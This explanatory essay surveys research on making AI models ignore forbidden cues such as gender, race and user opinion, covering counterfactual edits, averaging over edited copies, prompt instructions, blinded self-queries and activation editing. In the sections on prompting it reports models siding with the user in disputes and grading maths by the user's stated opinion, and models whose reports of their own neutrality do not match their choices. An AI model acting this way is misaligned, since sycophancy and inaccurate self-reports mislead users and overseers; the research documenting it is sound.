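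A reward model could still learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant, and keep rewarding it elsewhere. Experiments suggest that what it learns from these pairs carries over to other cases, at least in part. Srivastava and colleagues compared training on causal pairs alone with training on causal pairs plus several kinds of ties, and every version with ties did better. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, the full method scored 87.8% with one base model, against 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. With two of the three base models, however, it sometimes scored below the earlier method on the hard chat questions.

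Nobody had to list length, formatting or any other cue in advance. But what counts as a good answer now depends on the language model's list of qualities, and any quality missing from that list has no causal pairs.

### Where the decisions are made

Anyone who writes a cue edit makes all four decisions behind a ban, often without noticing. If the edits vary gender but not age, they ban only gender. If they change "Ms." but leave a women's college in place, they permit the model to use the college as a cue. Adding the pairs to the occupation data limits the ban to that task, so a translator built from the same model may still use pronouns.

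The label given to an edited example determines what the model learns to do instead of the forbidden behavior. Choosing it is easy when the model predicts occupations, because changing the name Peter to Petra doesn't change whether the person is an attorney. It is harder when the labels themselves reflect past discrimination. Imagine that recruiters scored men's applications at 80 and equally good applications from women at 60. Cue edits add a copy of each application with the gender of the name switched and the score unchanged. A model trained on both versions to minimize squared error will give everyone the average score, so it treats men and women equally, but the score depends on who happened to apply. It is 70 if men and women applied in equal numbers and 74 if 70% of the applicants were men.

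Content edits leave more to the editors' judgment. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared where they had made changes. The overlap averaged 25.5% and fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews. Each worker in effect decided which parts of a review express its verdict, so no single person determined what counts as relevant in the finished data. Joshi and He's results suggest that this variety is useful, because a mixture of edits covers more of the relevant features.

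Some methods identify spurious words automatically. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains several classifiers and finds the words that matter most to each. Words that matter to most of the classifiers count as relevant, and those that matter only to a minority count as spurious. A language model then rewrites the text to flip its label while keeping the spurious words. This vote can filter out the quirks of a single classifier, but it is unreliable for a cue that all of them have learned. In the 95% collection, most classifiers would probably rely on "she", so it would count as relevant. *COBA* lets engineers add words to the spurious list by hand and swaps gendered words separately, so a person still makes the decision for gender.

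*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that isolates the value of having a teacher judge whether an altered picture should keep its label. A generator alters a picture until an image classifier, the student, changes its answer. The teacher then compares the two pictures and decides whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose the student has to recognize blond hair and has seen few blond men. The generator may change the student's answer from "blond" to "not blond" by turning a blond woman into a blond man. The teacher can see that the hair is still blond, so the new picture goes into the training data with its old label. The teacher has to know what blond hair looks like but doesn't have to guess beforehand that the student is using gender as a cue.

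One test used pictures of a square on a background, in which the brightness of the square determined the label and the brightness of the background correlated with the label. A human teacher and a program that checked whether the changes fell on the square both improved the student, but an "oracle", a second model trained on data without the correlation, did best. As a control, another teacher accepted or discarded pictures by coin toss, and its student's accuracy fell back to chance.

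The control shows that the labels have to be right, because the random teacher added many wrong ones. It does not rule out that extra, correctly labeled pictures would help. A different comparison, on a version of the task with a stronger correlation, gives some evidence on this. Adding randomly altered pictures without any teacher raised average accuracy across the four combinations of label and cue from 51.1% to 54.9%, while the method with the oracle reached 94.5%. But most of the study's results use the oracle, and a developer who already had data without the correlation could train on that instead, while there is much less evidence for human teachers.

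### Can anyone change sex or race and nothing else?

Someone who edits a cue assumes that they can change a person's sex or race in a text and keep everything else fixed. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that the idea behind this assumption is confused. The paper criticizes the causal diagrams used in fairness research, in which arrows run from sex to, for example, an applicant's choice of department. These diagrams rely on *modularity*, the assumption that intervening on one arrow leaves the others unchanged.

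Their first example is religion. A diagram could show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. But these practices and beliefs are part of Catholicism, not effects of something that exists separately from them. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, it would make little sense to say that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects.

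Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works in a similar way. If people in a society associate men with mathematics and more men apply to study it, those facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman there. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting on a bare physical trait, which might be irrational or unkind. Rejecting women is a distinctive wrong because of the social meaning of being a woman. So a calculation that isolates the effect of sex from those associations removes what made the rejection discriminatory.

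For the biographies, the objection is that Petra differs from Peter in more than name and pronouns. She is a woman in a job that people associate with men, so a reader may interpret the same list of investigations differently.

The most useful reply here builds on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's concession that someone could describe a candidate to a decision-maker as a Catholic who does not attend Mass and observe the decision. They object to the general conclusions that people draw from such cases. A cue edit likewise needs only a second text. If a model gives Peter and Petra different answers, it responds to the words that differ, whatever sex ultimately is.

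Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind the diagrams, and the philosopher Clark Glymour defend them with a more ambitious reply. They argue that a cause can be real even if nobody could manipulate it in practice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the difficulty is conceptual, because removing part of what makes something what it is leaves a different thing, just as a water molecule without one of its hydrogen atoms is no longer water.

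The modest reply keeps cue edits usable but narrows what they establish. Equal answers for Peter and Petra show that the model does not rely on the edited words, but it could still treat women worse based on details the editor left unchanged. The objection also shows why grammar cannot settle some of an editor's choices. If Petra chaired a women's bar association, an editor changing her to Peter could have him chair the same association, a men's one or one of no stated kind. Each version has a different social meaning, and the right choice depends on what the ban is for.

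### Averaging over edited copies

A developer who cannot retrain a model can use cue edits when running it. An editor, usually another language model, writes one copy of the input for each value of the cue. The model answers every copy, and the developer averages the answers. For a biography whose duties fit both jobs equally, the answers are 0.95 for the male version and 0.05 for the female version, so the average is 0.5 whichever version was the original input.

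Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, explain why a simple version of this can fail an individual even though the same edits work in training. With enough training data, the model gets edited texts with every sort of incidental variation and learns that the cue does not matter. In operation, the model is no longer learning and gets only one rewrite or a few. Rewriting is partly random, so the editor may choose a slightly different phrase for Petra than for Peter, and the model may react to that phrase. Two people who differ only in gender can then get different answers, even if men and women get the same answers on average.

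They therefore propose a more flexible standard, *stratified invariance*. Let S be some further information about each person, such as their true occupation, and let Ŷ(man) and Ŷ(woman) be the answers the person would get as a man and as a woman. The standard requires that, for every answer y and every value s,

P(Ŷ(man) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(woman) = y | S = s)

If S is occupation, the same share of nurses should get the answer "nurse" whether they are all men or all women. Adding information to S makes the comparison more individual. When S is the same for everyone, the formula only compares averages over the whole population, and when S records everything else that affects the answer, it compares each person with themselves.

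Averaging or randomizing over edits meets the standard under two main conditions. First, the text and S together must reveal the cue, so that the editor can find and replace every trace of it. Second, the editor must be able to produce the text that the same person would have had with the other value of the cue, given S. Cotta and Maddison call this second condition their strongest assumption, because a language model's training data rarely contains both versions of a text. Checking the standard with ordinary data requires the further assumption that, within each value of S, no hidden factor links the cue to the answer. If that holds, an auditor can compare the answers given to men and women with the same S.

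Their practical method has the model remove the cue from the text, add a randomly chosen value and then answer, usually three times with a majority vote. If S is unknown, the model guesses it. In 27 combinations of task and model, using models from 2023 and 2024, this method reduced the measured bias in 23, while the best written instruction they tried reduced it in 14. In artificial tasks where they could control everything in S, adding information to S generally meant that more individuals got the same answer under both values of the cue, but never all of them.

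### Which weights to use

Even with a perfect editor, the developer must still choose how to weight the copies. Matton and colleagues show that this choice affects how confident the final answer is, but not how it ranks people, provided the weights are the same for everyone. If a biography's duties favor "attorney" by ten to one, the best estimate that ignores gender is a probability of 10/11, or 0.91. On the 95% collection, the model gives "attorney" a probability of 0.995 for the male version and 0.345 for the female version. The plain average, 0.67, is not confident enough, but people whose duties give stronger evidence always get a higher average than those whose duties give weaker evidence, so the ranking is right. A developer can also put all the weight on a neutral copy without the cue, which is similar to having a model query a blinded copy of itself.

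To get exactly 0.91, the weights have to match the share of men and women among people with those duties in the training data. Here that is about 87% men, since most people with such duties are attorneys and most attorneys are men:

0.868 × 0.995 + 0.132 × 0.345 ≈ 0.91

A developer who doesn't have the training data can use a language model to calculate how probable a whole text is. If the model has learned the training texts well, it assigns a higher probability to the male version of an attorney's biography than to the female one, and the ratio is close to that in the training data. Matton and colleagues use these probabilities as weights if three checks suggest that they are trustworthy, and otherwise use a plain average. The cue must shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.5, the weights must not be concentrated on one version of the text, and the weights must vary with the content in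 the expected direction.

They tested this on their six open-weight models, which have 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The cue strength was again 0.95 in training, and the test reversed the correlation. Some models learned to predict both the full text and the label, and others learned to predict only the label. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | What the models learned to predict | Original input | Average over edits | Trained on balanced data |
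|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mathematics | Text and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Grading mathematics | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Attorney or paralegal | Text and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Attorney or paralegal | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

For occupations, averaging did about as well as retraining on balanced data. The mathematics results were more mixed. Averaging beat balanced training in one case, and Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights are responsible. A model that has rarely seen correct solutions paired with the opinion "incorrect" assigns the text a higher probability when opinion and solution agree, so the weights provide a second signal of whether the solution is correct. In the label-only case, the averaged models graded only 52% of the solutions correctly, compared with 72% after balanced training. Averaging can remove a cue's influence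 without teaching the model the grading skill it failed to learn while relying on that cue.

Averaging also helped models that had received no special training. On mathematics with the same reversed opinions, these models scored 0.113 because they tended to agree with the user. Averaging raised their score to 0.609. For occupations, the gain was small, from 0.762 to 0.792.

Removing the cue lowers performance when the cue still predicts the label. In the models that learned both text and label, averaging lowered AUROC from 0.961 to 0.725 for mathematics and from 0.988 to 0.921 for occupations.

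All of this depends on how well the editor works. Matton and colleagues assume that it sets the cue to the chosen value, leaves the relevant content unchanged and produces text like the model's training data. For the probability weights, the copies must also be equally natural, because clumsy wording in the female version would lower its probability for reasons unrelated to gender. These assumptions are easy to meet in mathematics, where the cue is one sentence at the end and a simple rule can replace it. There, averaging gave the same AUROC whether the correlation matched the training data or was reversed.

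For the biographies, Claude Opus changed pronouns, titles, gendered nouns, first names and names inside email addresses, and Claude Sonnet checked the result. The AUROC now varied slightly with the gender in the original biography, between 0.921 and 0.930 for models that learned text and label, so the edits left a trace of the original. The test also somewhat favored the method, because it included only paralegals whose biographies the editor had managed to write as a man's, as a woman's and without gender. A real application would also include texts on which the editor fails.

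Finally, someone has to name the cue and list its values before the editor can start. Matton and colleagues knew that the user's opinion would be one of three fixed sentences. An opinion that a user hints at halfway through a question is harder to edit. A cue that nobody has thought of, like the golf in the attorneys' biographies, stays in every copy.

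## What happens when a model is told in words to ignore a cue?

When a developer adds "do not let race influence this decision" to a loan application, the applicant's race is still in the text. A language model computes its answer from all of that text, including both the race and the instruction. To obey, it has to give the answer it would have given if the race had not been mentioned. People find this hard too. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias, in which people misjudge what they would have thought before learning a fact, even when experimenters tell them to correct for it.

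An instruction to ignore race identifies the forbidden cue but leaves open the other three decisions behind a ban: whether a surname or a neighborhood counts as race, whether the ban still holds if the applicant asks about a program for minority-owned businesses, and which answer should replace the one that race affected. The model's answer still reflects some interpretation of these points, which nobody wrote down and which may differ from one model or application to the next. If the ban is taught through counterfactual examples instead, a critic can at least read the edited pairs.

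Small changes in wording can also select a different policy. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2025), had language models predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They told the models to ignore sex completely, to predict high incomes for women and men at the same rate, or to predict them slightly more often for women. A model that ignores sex can still predict high incomes more often for men, because it can use occupation and working hours, so it may have to use sex to equalize the rates.

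The instructions brought the two rates closer together in some of the four open-weight models, but no wording worked reliably in all of them. Cherepanova and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the instruction over 100 rounds, with feedback on the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one. For Mixtral 8x7B, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.95, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.78 to 0.94, but a second fairness measure, which compares error rates between the sexes, fell from 0.90 to 0.79. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same people's data to choose the best prompts and to calculate the reported ratios.

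### Equal treatment or the blinded answer

In an encouraging early study from 2023, Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a scholarship, and varied the person's race, gender and age. Adding sentences such as "it is illegal to discriminate" to the prompt significantly reduced the differences in decisions between groups.

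Christian and Mazor re-examined these scenarios and found faults. Prompts that should have differed only in race also differed in other words in over 91% of cases. For example, a 60-year-old military recruit was "young" if she was a Black woman and "elderly" if she was a white woman. In two scenarios, "yes" was the bad outcome for the person. The researchers therefore kept 65 scenarios and turned each into a template in which only race, gender and the matching grammar could change. Combining two genders with four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they", giving each scenario a blinded baseline.

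They tested GPT-4.1, a commercial model, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight one, and measured the log-odds of "yes" in units called logits. With no instruction, stating race and gender moved GPT-4.1 away from its blinded answer by 3.85 logits on average, which multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 47. The table gives this average distance for each way of asking.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
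|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An order to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what the model would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy of the scenario, with a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every addition moved the models' answers further from their blinded answers, but the average differences between groups mostly shrank. Under the three plain instructions, both models still favored Black people, and Qwen's bias toward women grew slightly under two of them. With the redacted copy, neither race nor gender significantly predicted the answers, although for GPT-4.1 the distance from the blinded answers was still almost twice what it had been with no instruction.

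The two measures disagree because they compare different things:

gap = average of (answer for a woman − answer for a man)

distance = average of |answer − blinded answer|

Suppose an application is a toss-up when blinded, so the blinded answer is zero, and an instruction has the following effect.

| | Woman | Man | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| With instruction | +4 | +4 | 0 | 4 |

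The gap has closed, but her chance of approval has risen from 73% to 98%, and his from 27% to 98%. Something like this happened in the experiment, where both models leaned more toward "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. Gaps can also cancel out across scenarios. GPT-4.1 favored men for a scholarship by 0.67 logits by default, but favored women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. A reversal like that can offset a bias in another scenario, so the average looks fair while the model still treats individual applicants differently because of their gender.

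Which measure is better depends on what the ban is for. A regulator comparing the treatment of men and women might accept the second row of the table. A bank would object to approving nearly everyone, as would a hospital allocating a scarce treatment. If each person should get the decision that the rest of the file supports, distance from the blinded answer is the better measure, but only if that answer is sound. The blinded answer is just the model's output with less information, and if it is too harsh on everyone, moving away from it could be an improvement. A developer who wants to compensate a disadvantaged group would reject both measures. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding what the model should do instead, which is the fourth decision behind a ban.

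The distances may also overstate the problem. Moving from 5 logits to 10 counts as a distance of 5, but it raises the probability of "yes" only from 99.3% to 99.995%, which changes no decision. The blinded prompts did not include the anti-bias sentences, so some of the distance may come from adding any such sentence, whether or not the model has seen anyone's race. Adding the same instruction to the blinded prompts would have helped to separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of race.

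### Letting the model ask a blinded copy

While the original scenario was still in the conversation, adding a redacted version did not make the models answer as they would have if they had seen only the redacted one. Christian and Mazor therefore gave each model a tool that lets it prompt a fresh copy of itself. The copy has no access to the conversation, so if the prompt omits race, race cannot affect its answer.

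How often the models used the tool depended on the wording of the instruction. GPT-4.1 called the copy 24% of the time and Qwen 30% when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never called it when told not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but when told to ignore them it left gendered pronouns in a third of its calls, and Qwen did so in 78%. The models often treated "gender information" as if it did not include "she". The second decision behind a ban is what counts as the cue's presence, and the models handled it badly here.

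To test the idea without these mistakes, the researchers supplied correctly redacted prompts and passed the copy's answers back. Both models mostly followed those answers. Their own answers were closer to the blinded baseline than with no instruction, and no significant group differences remained. Redaction was easier in these scenarios than it would be in practice, because race and gender appeared only as explicit words and pronouns. In a real application, the name of a college or club could still reveal the applicant's race or gender to the copy after redaction.

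The models followed the copy less often when the cue was the user's side in a dispute. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes, and always included both sides' full accounts. Marking a position as the user's increased support for it by 9.34 logits in GPT-4.1 and 16.10 in Qwen. No instruction reduced Qwen's figure below 11 logits. In GPT-4.1, two instructions reduced the effect to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, while "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor" reversed it to 5.94 logits against the user.

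The blinded copy received the same accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Some bias toward the user remained, though much less than under instructions alone. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76% when it did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. For each model, the difference was not significant under one of the instructions.

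Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the evidence doesn't seem to require that conclusion. A model could produce the same pattern without intent if its answer depended partly on the copy's verdict and partly on which side was the user's. Either way, the log is useful because it contains the redacted question, the copy's answer and the final answer, so a developer can find every override. A developer who wants no overrides can use the copy's answer, but then the final decision can't depend on race or gender even where it should, as in some medical cases.

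### Instructions that bring the cue in

The wording of an instruction can also affect the answer in ways the developer did not intend. Guidance on medical AI increasingly recommends asking models to reason with attention to diversity and equity. Mardian and Liu (2026) tested a side effect of this advice in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*. Such a prompt asks the model to consider demographic groups rather than ignore them, but it shows how a single sentence can change what a model treats as relevant.

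The researchers gave 47 models 500 questions from each of four medical question sets. Each question came in four versions: one unchanged, one with an irrelevant sentence added, such as one about avoiding "aerodynamic shortcuts", one with sensible clinical advice of similar length, and one with an instruction to account for disparities affecting, for example, racial and ethnic minorities. A language model then judged whether each response had introduced a demographic attribute that was not in the question.

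The equity prompt raised the rate from 0.7% to 33.1%, and the rate rose in all 47 models. The irrelevant sentence left it at 0.7%, and the rate with the equity prompt was a median of 18 times the rate with the clinical advice. So the effect comes from the sentence's content, not its length. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity prompt was phrased. The four leading commercial models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 49%, while models specially trained on medicine averaged 19%. Mardian and Liu suspect that models treat the sentence as a request for demographic content, which would explain why the effect is larger in models that follow instructions well, but they did not test this.

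Most of the additions were harmless. 91% were general statements about populations rather than claims about the patient, and 68% were correct epidemiology that left the answer unchanged. A stricter check by a second model found that only 0.71% of responses to the equity prompt attached an invented attribute to the patient. The added demographics changed the answer in 2.4% of responses, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, a 40-year-old woman had a painless, enlarging swelling in her neck. With the equity prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis. In the other three versions, it correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis.

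Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, a smaller drop than we would expect if 2.4% of answers had turned wrong. Either the equity prompt also corrected some answers, or the judge attributed some mistakes to demographics when the models would have made them anyway.

Wording can have a similar effect even when nobody intended it as an instruction. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advertisement led most of the tested models to score non-White candidates higher than White ones, by up to 2.03 points in Gemma 3. According to the paper, researchers disagree about whether such a preference is a bias or a corrective. An employer who added the language to encourage applicants in general would have changed the ranking without taking a position on that question.

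### Telling the model what to use instead

When an instruction bans a cue without saying what to use instead, one remedy is to name the replacement. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) draw a causal diagram of how a social category such as gender can reach a model's answer, and match prompts to the different routes. In their example, a driver offers a teacher a ride, "but she had an accident on the way", and the model has to decide whom "she" refers to. The correct answer is the driver, who was at the wheel, but a model that associates teaching with women may choose the teacher.

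One prompt forbids the use of gender information. Another asks the model to assume that men and women are equally common in both occupations. A third directs the model to the facts by first having it compare two versions of the sentence without the pronoun, one in which the driver has the accident and one in which the teacher does, and pick the more likely one. The developer then puts that judgment in front of the original question. This resembles asking a blinded copy, because the model forms its judgment from a text without gender in it.

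Li and colleagues prove that the answer is independent of gender if the prompts block every route in the diagram. But the routes run through the model's internal representations, which a prompt's author can't observe, so the proof doesn't show that any particular prompt blocks them. Their experiments measured the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and matching sentences that go against them. Combining the factual comparison with the equal-numbers assumption cut GPT-4's gap from 15.5 points to 2.2 and raised its accuracy on the sentences that go against stereotype from 82.5% to 94.6%. Claude 2's gap fell from 24.6 points to 1.1, but mostly because its accuracy on the stereotypical sentences dropped from 92.1% to 75.2%.

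A separate breakdown for GPT-4 indicates that the improvement came from the factual comparison. On sentences that go against stereotype, GPT-4 was right 71% of the time by default, 72% with only the equal-numbers assumption, and 92% with only the factual comparison. This pattern makes sense because the comparison gives the model something else to base its answer on, while an assumption about how many drivers are women does not. These are old models, and newer ones may not need the help.

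Developers often don't know which cue to name. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried a general warning instead. They collected 124 images in which a misleading feature had led GPT-4o to the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. In the prompt, they warned that an image might contain spurious features and told the model to describe them, then answer without relying on them. The model therefore had to identify the misleading cue as well as ignore it.

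| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning about spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

Random guessing would score 40.7%, so the warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from far below chance to about chance. Its starting score is low partly because the researchers built the collection from GPT-4o's mistakes. On newly generated images with the same misleading features, the warning raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 58.1%, and this gain is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit. On ordinary images, the warning lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 80.5% to 78.6%.

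Training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on generated images for some of the misleading features, and its accuracy on features it had not been trained on rose to 78.4%. But its overall performance fell by about 14 points, evidently because some of the misleading features had been helping it with ordinary images.

### Asking which identity terms matter

A model told to ignore all identity cues can lose information it needs to answer a question. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks whether identity terms are relevant before removing them. One program finds the identity terms in a user's question. A language model then checks whether removing each term would change the facts or rules needed for a correct answer. It deletes the term if removal would not change them,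 and keeps it in unclear cases. A separate model call answers the rewritten question. If a high school student asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the system should delete "high school student" and keep "Jewish males".

The researchers tested 18 identities, including religions, age groups and levels of education, on three open-weight models. They measured how much the quality of the answers for each identity differed from the average across all identities. The rewriter reduced this variation by 77% on questions about common misconceptions and by 57% to 89% on three other tests. A plain instruction to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona" reduced it by 11%, 73% and 10% on three of the tests, but increased it by 32% on the fourth, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. The differences were small to begin with, and on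 the misconceptions test Llama 3.3's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points between identities.

Two of the researchers judged 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions acceptable. The failures show how much the system depends on its test of relevance. It wrongly deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and wrongly kept "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans' working hours have increased. Someone still has to define relevance, but here the definition is a sentence in the system's prompt that critics can read and dispute. That is an advantage over the instruction to "ignore identity". However, the system only handles identities that a user states, and leaves in place writing style, which can also reveal a user's background.

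### Recent models and harder cues

Tests on newer models have had mixed results. *RupeeBias* (2026) examined economic guidance for people in India and added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." This usually reduced demographic differences. GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.5 improved clearly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had less bias to remove and changed little. But the sentence increased bias in some cases, though in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, it did so only for GLM 5.1. In a hiring test, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither a statement encouraging diversity nor a request for reasons consistently reduced gender bias.

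In some simple tasks, models may show little bias for an instruction to correct. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations without any anti-bias instruction. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They also stress that a model's answers can change when the same prompt is repeated, and cite a study of clinical decisions in which this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated pairs, depending on the model. An apparent improvement after an instruction is weak evidence that the instruction worked unless it is larger than this variation.

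An instruction to ignore a cue is harder to follow when the cue overlaps with content that should count. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) had two older open-weight models grade correct answers written in standard, informal, ungrammatical or non-native English. The prompt told the models not to penalize style. They mostly complied in mathematics and programming, but informal language still lowered essay scores by 1.9 points out of 10 with Llama 3.3 and 1.2 with Qwen2.5. An answer to an equation is right or wrong in any style, but the quality of an argument is harder to separate from how the student expresses it. Rewriting the essays in different styles may also have weakened some of the arguments. There was no run without the instruction, so it may have reduced the penalties even though it didn't eliminate them.

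A model told to ignore a cue may also avoid whatever carries the cue. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which models had access to a tool whose description used language about strain, and they reported a task as less aversive after using it. Telling Gemini and Grok to treat that language as cosmetic did not remove the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 responded to the instruction by no longer using the tool, with no uses in ten runs, compared with 32 before. Avoiding the tool removes any influence its description had through use, but also any benefit the tool might have offered.

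Asking the model whether it has complied is not a reliable check. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) studied models that play the part of users with specified attributes. When a description stated that the user was neutral about something, the models reported that neutrality accurately, but irrelevant labels still shifted their choices. In ten-turn conversations, a more specific instruction that set out a scope and a default reduced unwanted influence between attributes in all eight commercial models tested. Scope and default are two of the things that the instruction "do not let race influence this decision" leaves unspecified.

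## How are internal features edited, and who picks them?

An internal edit changes the numbers that a model computes, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction to ignore a cue. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates the list. Researchers call the list at a given layer an *activation* and treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which a concept such as gender varies. Moving an activation one way along the gender direction makes later layers respond more as they would to a man, and moving it the other way, more as they would to a woman. To stop later layers from using gender, a developer can move everyone's activations to the same position along that direction.

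### From two groups of examples to a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two labeled groups of texts, such as biographies of men and of women. The developer runs the model on both groups, averages the activations for each and subtracts one average from the other. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and the average was (3, 1) for men and (1, 1) for women. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction u = (1, 0).

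An activation's position along u is the dot product v·u, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For v = (2.8, 1.4), it is 2.8 × 1 + 1.4 × 0 = 2.8. *Projection* subtracts this component entirely:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

The activation becomes (0, 1.4). *Affine editing* moves the activation to a chosen position b instead of to zero:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The usual choice for b is the midpoint between the two groups, here (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which gives (2, 1.4).

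After either edit, everyone has the same first number, so later layers cannot use it to distinguish men from women. But the two edits can lead to very different answers. Suppose the later layers add 2.94 to the log-odds of "attorney" for every unit by which the first number exceeds 2. The average man then gets +2.94 and the average woman −2.94, as in the 95% collection. Anyone whose duties fit both jobs equally well, whether man or woman, gets a probability of 0.5 after affine editing but 0.003 after projection. This is because projection sets the first number to zero, which lies beyond the women's average, so the later layers treat everyone as an extreme case of a woman.

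Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had a practical version of this problem when they used such edits to reduce race and gender bias in hiring decisions. Projection worked in early trials on two open-weight models, but it stopped Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large. Karvonen and Marks therefore used affine editing and set b at the midpoint, which they call neutral.

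Treating the midpoint as neutral settles the fourth decision behind a ban, which is what the model should do instead of using the cue. The midpoint gives both groups equal weight regardless of their size, but it works as intended only if later layers respond evenly on both sides of it. If those layers reacted to gender only when the first number exceeded 2.5, using the midpoint would give everyone the answer that women got before. Comparing the edited model's answers with the blinded baseline would reveal this problem.

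The labeled examples determine which cue the ban covers and what counts as its presence. Karvonen and Marks used the scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, and compared Black with White people and men with women. They made no directions for other racial groups or for age. Each direction represents whatever differed on average between the two groups' texts, which can include the stray differences in wording that Christian and Mazor found in these scenarios. Random differences cancel out over many examples, but if one racial group's texts say "young" more often, the "race" direction will partly represent age.

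### An early warning from word vectors

Removing a direction may not remove the concept. The early evidence comes from *word vectors*, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from supposedly neutral words. They wanted "nurse" to be equally far from "he" and "she" but "father" to keep its link to "man", so someone had to list the words that are gendered by definition.

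Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remained after the edit. They took the 500 words that the original vectors associated most strongly with men and the 500 they associated most strongly with women, leaving out words on the list of exemptions. An algorithm then sorted the edited vectors into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. The same test gave a higher accuracy, 96.53%, for a different method that trained new word vectors designed to confine gender to one number.

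Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". So a résumé classifier that learns to mark down some of these words can still mark down the others. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

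Some of what they recovered was ordinary meaning, because the 1,000 words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose vectors should reflect a connection with women. The results for occupations are more troubling. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbors were words associated with men, and the correlation between this count and the occupation's original bias fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after the edit.

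### What equal averages guarantee

*Concept erasure* means changing activations so that a concept can no longer be read from them. Researchers test it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover the concept. A linear probe bases its answer on a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an edit defeats all linear probes exactly when the groups that the concept distinguishes have the same average activation.

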